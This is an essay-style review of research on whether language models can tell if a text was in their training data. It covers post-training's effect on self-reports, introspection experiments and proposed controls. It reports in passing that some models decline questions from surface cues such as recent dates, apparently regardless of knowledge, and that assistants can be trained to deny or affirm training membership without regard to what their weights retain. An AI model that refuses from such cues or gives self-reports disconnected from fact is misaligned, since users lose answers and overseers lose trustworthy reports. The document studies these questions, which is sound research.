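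The sensory explanation doesn't fit the task well, because the models perceived nothing. Both kinds of words were tokens in the same conversation, and the chat format marks which messages came from the user. To find the source of a word, the model only had to check whether the user's message had contained it. A person with the transcript in front of her would make almost no mistakes. The researchers also left the context window at the software's default length. If the conversation was longer than this, the early pairs would have dropped out, and the models would have been answering about words they could no longer access.

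The study is relevant to long conversations, where an assistant may treat its own earlier guess as something the user told it. Like Chauvet's word-list test, it doesn't show whether a model can tell where it learned something in training, because the word pairs never affected the weights.

### Lists in the prompt

The same applies to experiments that present a study list in the prompt. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 pairs of invented objects and locations, then had it classify pairs as old or new. Each new pair combined an object and a location from different pairs on the list, like the rearranged word pairs in tests on people.

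The model accepted nearly all the old pairs, whether an object had appeared with one location (97.0%) or with 20 (98.8%), but its false alarms rose from 16.9% to 52.5% as the number of locations increased. They also rose during the test, from 12.7% to 64.9%, as the conversation grew longer. People also find it harder to retrieve a fact about something when that thing is linked to many other facts, so the result is relevant to the behavioural claim. But the studied pairs existed only in the context window, as the paper points out. The errors came from searching imperfectly through text that was available throughout, whereas a model answering a question about its training data has no such text to search.

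Either kind of experiment could be adapted to test knowledge stored in a model's weights. For reality monitoring, researchers could have a model supply the second word in half of the word pairs and people supply it in the other half, train the model on all the pairs, and ask it in a new conversation which words were its own. A high score would be hard to interpret, because a model tends to supply words that it finds probable. It could do well without any memory of having written the words, by answering "my own" whenever the second word is easy to predict from the first. The researchers would again need a reference model, here a copy that had not been trained on the pairs.

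## Self-report: what post-training does to answers about training data

A program outside the model measures loss and most other signals that a text was in the training data. A reply such as "yes, I was trained on this" comes from the assistant itself, which learned to word such replies mainly in post-training. The "yes" may come from a trace of the text, from a low criterion for saying yes, or from a learned way of answering questions about itself.

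### Two assistants from one pretrained model

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on data that includes a parish's minutes from 1911, then builds a cautious assistant and a forthcoming assistant from that model. The cautious assistant is trained on example conversations that teach it to deny having any record of particular documents. The forthcoming assistant is trained on examples that teach it to describe its training data as a broad collection of archives, books and websites. Neither set of examples mentions the minutes.

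Afterwards, the loss on the minutes might be 3.61 for the cautious assistant and 3.60 for the forthcoming one. But when a user pastes the minutes and asks whether they were in the training data, the cautious assistant says no and the forthcoming one says yes. They would probably give the same answers about fake minutes written this morning.

A simple formula separates the influences on such an answer:

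log(P(yes)/P(no)) = b + k·t + m·c.

Here b is the assistant's overall tendency to say yes, t is the trace (how much the exposure lowered the loss), and c is how much the text looks like typical training data. The weights k and m set how strongly the answer depends on t and c, respectively. Changing b is like moving the criterion. Post-training that rewards plausible answers might make m large and leave k at zero. Among texts that look equally typical, the answer would then give no information about which were in the training data, whatever the value of b.

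Even if k is not zero, a user would hardly notice the trace's effect. Suppose t is 0.02, about the average effect of one exposure in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, and k is 5. The trace then adds 0.1 to the log-odds of "yes", which raises an even chance to 52.5%. If the other terms add up to −4 for the cautious assistant and 3 for the forthcoming one, the trace raises the first's chance of saying "yes" from 1.8% to 2.0% and the second's from 95.3% to 95.7%.

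### Questioning a model about people

Models can be wrong about their own training even when their developers have published the right answer. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave the wrong knowledge cutoff, possibly because it repeated a date from text about another model. Similarly, a model trained on many replies from another company's assistant could name that company as its maker.

In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) used ideas from police interviewing to test whether a model had been trained on information about a particular person, without relying on what the model said about its training. In one method, they gave the model the person's name and 20 related names, places or dates, and asked who the person was. They repeated the question 14 times with the clues in a different order, then measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The answers should repeat the same facts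 if the model knows the person, and contradict each other if it is making things up.

They tested this on open models with known training data. The best version had an AUC of 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organisations on OpenLLaMA-7B. On the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data is not public, the best AUC for people was 0.94. These figures are far higher than those for single documents, but the comparison is probably too easy.

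The people in the training data were subjects of Wikipedia articles, and each person's clues came from the article about them. For the people supposedly not in the data, Zhu and Yang invented names by joining parts of two real names, and took each clue from a different, randomly chosen article. Only the real people's clues therefore fit together. A model could give more consistent answers about a real person because it has learned how the clues are related, even if it had never been trained on a text about that person. For invented people, Qwen sometimes replied that the list seemed to be "a random assortment of names and dates".

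A better test would use real people with equally coherent clues and withhold all texts about a random half of them from training. Even then, a positive result would show only that the training data contained information about the person, not that it contained a particular document.

### What makes a model decline to answer

An assistant can also say that it does not know. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines when Qwen3-1.7B, an assistant with 1.7 billion weights, does this. Kazei asked it 784 factual questions, 296 about matters before its knowledge cutoff and 488 about later ones. The earlier group included obscure facts that were probably in the training data but that the model was likely to get wrong, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony.

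The model answered 156 of the 296 earlier questions incorrectly and declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about matters after the cutoff, and nearly all began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Almost every later question named a year, so the model seems to have learned to decline because a date is recent rather than because it doesn't know the answer. The date alone can't explain every refusal, though, because the model also gave wrong answers to 246 of the later questions. A probe of its activations was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the questions' wording at predicting which of the later questions it would decline.

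Qwen3-1.7B therefore answers by default, as the Polish models that Brzezinka tested seemed to. Earlier work had suggested that Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku instead decline by default, and that a known name suppresses this. When Kazei asked Llama 3.2 3B the same questions, it was right about as often as Qwen, but it declined 97.5% of the later questions that it did not answer correctly, compared with about 37% for Qwen.

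He attributes the difference to post-training. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that teaches the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the Qwen3 report describes nothing similar. This explanation is plausible, but the models also had different pretraining. To isolate the effect of post-training, one would have to apply both methods to the same pretrained model.

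Kazei also steered Qwen towards refusing questions that it had answered wrongly. Nearly all its replies then began like a refusal, but only about 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. He got a similar share of refusals by writing the opening words for the model and letting it continue. An assistant that begins "I don't have access to my training data" may likewise be repeating a learned opening, regardless of what its weights retain about the text.

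### Learning to describe oneself without lessons in it

Post-training can change a model's answers about itself even if the training includes no questions about the model. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions so that 50 randomly chosen labels appeared as the first or second word of its replies. They then asked it questions that were not in this training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model became better at naming the labels it had learned to produce.

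The researchers see this as an explanation of how models come to describe themselves without being trained to. But when the model is asked about its first word, its answer must also begin with a word. If it has learned to begin its replies with certain labels, it may begin this one the same way and be correct without describing anything. The researchers also restricted its output to the 50 labels. The result shows that training on a behaviour can produce correct answers about that behaviour, but not that the model looked anything up about itself.

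The same habit would not work for questions about whether a text was in the training data. Training on the parish minutes makes the model slightly more likely to continue them correctly, but it does not make the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it was trained on them, unless something links that answer to its ability to continue the text.

### Beating an outsider with the same evidence

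People seem to know some of their own states in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can feel but others have to infer from her behaviour. The paper defines privileged access for a language model similarly, as access to information that the model can recover because its internal states encode it, but that an observer who knows only the model's input and output cannot reliably recover.

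In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if it learns about an internal state more reliably than any third party could using the same amount of computation or less. They compare meeting a weaker standard to learning that you have a fever from a thermometer reading taken while you were asleep. You can report the fever correctly, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

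They applied this test to temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Other models given the same request and sentence judged the temperature just as well as the model that had written it, but no model did better than guessing.

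Other experiments have found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from examples of it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that the first model's predictions were better, although the second was equally well informed. The advantage appeared mainly in simple tasks and did not reliably carry over to new kinds of task. Naphade and colleagues found a similar advantage without special training, for example when models predicted a particular word of their own reply or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. However, the other models in their comparison had not learned from examples of the behaviour they were predicting.

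Singh and colleagues point out that a model might predict its behaviour by simulating it, computing what it would say and reporting that. This counts as privileged access, but it would help little with questions about membership in the training data. Simulating how it would continue the parish minutes doesn't establish whether they were in that data, and the model cannot rerun its pretraining to check.

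In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about whether it will answer a question correctly, which is closer to memory. They trained one probe on the model's own activations and others on the activations of different models reading the same question. On full sets of questions, the probe trained on the model's own activations did little or no better than the others. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could often predict one model's success from signs that another would succeed.

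The researchers then looked only at questions on which the two models differed. The model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions in all nine comparisons, but none on mathematics. This is consistent with models retaining different facts, though the evidence concerns what a probe can read rather than what a model says.

Agreement between models would also distort a membership test, because developers collect much of their data from the same websites. If a researcher asked Llama whether a paragraph was in Qwen's training data, Llama might answer correctly because of its own trace of the paragraph. Qwen might then do no better than Llama, even if Qwen's answers did depend on its own traces. A fair comparison would need texts that only one of the two models had trained on.

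The two definitions also give different results for a model that judges membership from its own loss. Someone who sees only the pasted text and the reply cannot calculate that loss, so the judgement would meet Aoki and colleagues' definition. It would not be introspection by Song and colleagues' standard, because someone who can run the model can get the loss from a single pass through the text, which takes no more computation than having the model read it. The judgement would still satisfy the causal claim, because the answer would depend on the trace.

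### Noticing that something is unusual

The best-known evidence for introspection comes from an experiment Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published in 2025. He added a pattern representing a concept, such as bread, to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought, which they sometimes did. The text in the context window was the same with and without the injection, so an outsider could not have detected the injection by reading it.

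*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. At the layer where detection worked best, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen correctly named the concept in at most 14% of replies and Llama in at most 13%, and three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

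Some of the positive answers did not reflect detection. At many layers, an injection made the models as likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that they had. Even at a layer where Qwen did better on questions about itself, it claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands, although detection was still more common than such false claims. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is.

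Singh and colleagues doubt even that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often classified these as injections too, although the instructions explained the difference. The models may detect only that their state is unusual, whatever the cause. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's model, which is not available outside Anthropic.

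They also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent something about its own states. All of a model's computations use its internal states, yet nobody thinks a model introspects when it labels a film review as positive. This stronger requirement matters less for membership, because a reply that depended on the trace of a text would be useful evidence even if the model did not represent itself as having a memory.

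The smoke alarm problem still matters, because an assistant could respond only to how predictable a text is. It would then say yes to the office email and no to the parish minutes.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A model may also have the relevant information in its activations but fail to use it in its answer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations on one of them and asked which one. Early in pretraining, a probe on the model's activations could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

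The model learned to report the location without any post-training, so post-training is not the only source of correct self-reports. But the result depended heavily on which layer the researchers altered. When they altered a later layer, the finished base model was right only 37.7% of the time. The changes were also four times as large as the model's typical activations, whereas the trace of one training document is tiny. If a model needs much of its pretraining to report such a large change, it is unlikely to report the trace of one document without being trained to do so.

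Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found a similar delay with knowledge that training had stored in a model's weights. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had preferences, for instance about noise and price, that the training data never stated. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much each feature mattered to the character.

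| Stage of training | Correlation between choices and hidden preferences | Correlation between choices and reported preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The earlier model chose well but described its preferences poorly. The later one described them well, although nobody had trained it to. The researchers then made 32 matched pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same data about a new character. Both chose well, but only the one built on the later model reported its preferences accurately.

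The models that reported accurately also differed internally from the others. For each model, the researchers estimated which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means an identical pattern. This suggests that the accurate reports drew partly on the same stored preferences as the choices. A similar comparison could show whether an assistant's "yes" to a question about a trained text uses the same parts of the network that make the text more predictable.

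### Training an answer to depend on the trace

A developer could try to train an assistant to give better answers about its data. Training on accurate answers is not enough, because it can lead to the causal bypass that Tang and colleagues found in reports about single units, where the model inferred a unit's value from the text instead of using the unit itself. They reduced the bypass by replacing the unit's value with a random one during training and teaching the model to report the replacement, which it could not infer from the text.

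This training made reports more accurate when the researchers altered the value and when the text was of an unfamiliar kind. But the skill did not extend to units or layers left out of the training.

The equivalent for membership would be to exclude a random half of some document collection from pretraining. In post-training, the developer would teach the assistant to say yes to some of the included documents and no to some of the excluded ones, then test it on other documents from both halves. Because the split would be random, the assistant could not infer the answer from a document's style or subject.

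Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned to report training stages in much this way, but it had seen each alias many times. For data seen only once in pretraining, the best signal Banaei and colleagues found without a reference model performed close to chance. An assistant might find a better signal in its activations, but training can't teach it to report information that its weights don't retain.

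### How people explain themselves

People cannot always reliably identify the causes of their behaviour either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain what they did with a plausible theory of why someone would do it, and sincerely believe the explanation. Psychologists call this confabulation. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an onlooker with the same theory should be able to explain the behaviour just as well. Researchers now make this comparison between language models, setting a model's explanation of its own behaviour against another model's explanation of it.

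Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance between this account and their results. In both, a real signal indicates that something has happened, and the explanation of what it was comes afterwards. Judgements about memory can work this way too. Singh and colleagues cite 1997 research by Asher Koriat suggesting that people may judge how well they have memorised something from shallow cues such as familiarity, rather than from the memory itself.

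A reader who infers that she must have read something at university may therefore be doing much the same thing as an assistant that says "this was probably in my training data". For such answers, people and models seem to differ only in degree.

But people can do more than infer. The reader who remembers the train can mention something that is neither on the page nor implied by it, and other people can sometimes confirm it. She also learned to say "I remember" partly from people who knew what had happened to her and could correct her. An assistant learns to talk about its training from examples written by people who usually don't know what its weights retain about a particular text. Developers could reduce this difference in how the two learn to report, because they have records of the training data.

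Alternatively, an ordinary assistant's answer may not depend on the trace at all. In that case k is zero, and the assistant would differ in kind from a person who sometimes remembers, whereas if k is small but positive, they would differ only in degree. Asking a single assistant more questions cannot establish whether k is zero.

### Asking models trained with and without the text

The decisive control tests the causal claim directly by asking the same question of models trained with and without the text. Their training should otherwise be identical, including the post-training examples and their order. None of those examples should mention the test documents.

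Banaei and colleagues' two models, one trained with the inserted documents and one without, already meet most of these conditions because both went through the same post-training. A researcher could ask both assistants about every inserted document and its held-out partner, 7,814 pairs in all. The invented figures below show how often they might answer yes.

| Assistant | Inserted documents | Held-out partners |
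|---|---|---|
| Trained with the inserted documents | 61% | 58% |
| Trained without them | 59% | 58% |

The effect of the exposure would be (61 − 58) − (59 − 58), or 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes any general tendency to say yes and any difference in how plausible the two sets of documents look. With one answer per document from each assistant, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, so an effect this small could still be chance. Asking several times, or reading the probability of "yes" directly, would give a more precise estimate.

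The researchers should also measure the loss on the inserted documents. If it differs between the assistants but their answers do not, training left a trace that the answers do not reflect. Varying the number of copies would show whether the answers begin to change after, say, eight or 32 exposures. The researchers could also show an assistant both documents from a pair and ask which one was in the training data. This would help if the assistant has learned to answer that it cannot know, although it might still refuse to choose.

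If the answers do differ, a third model could help show why. It would train on texts that resemble the inserted documents, but not on the documents themselves, until it predicted the documents as well as the first model does. If an assistant made from this third model answered yes as often as the one made from the first, its answers would depend on how predictable the documents are rather than on having trained on them.
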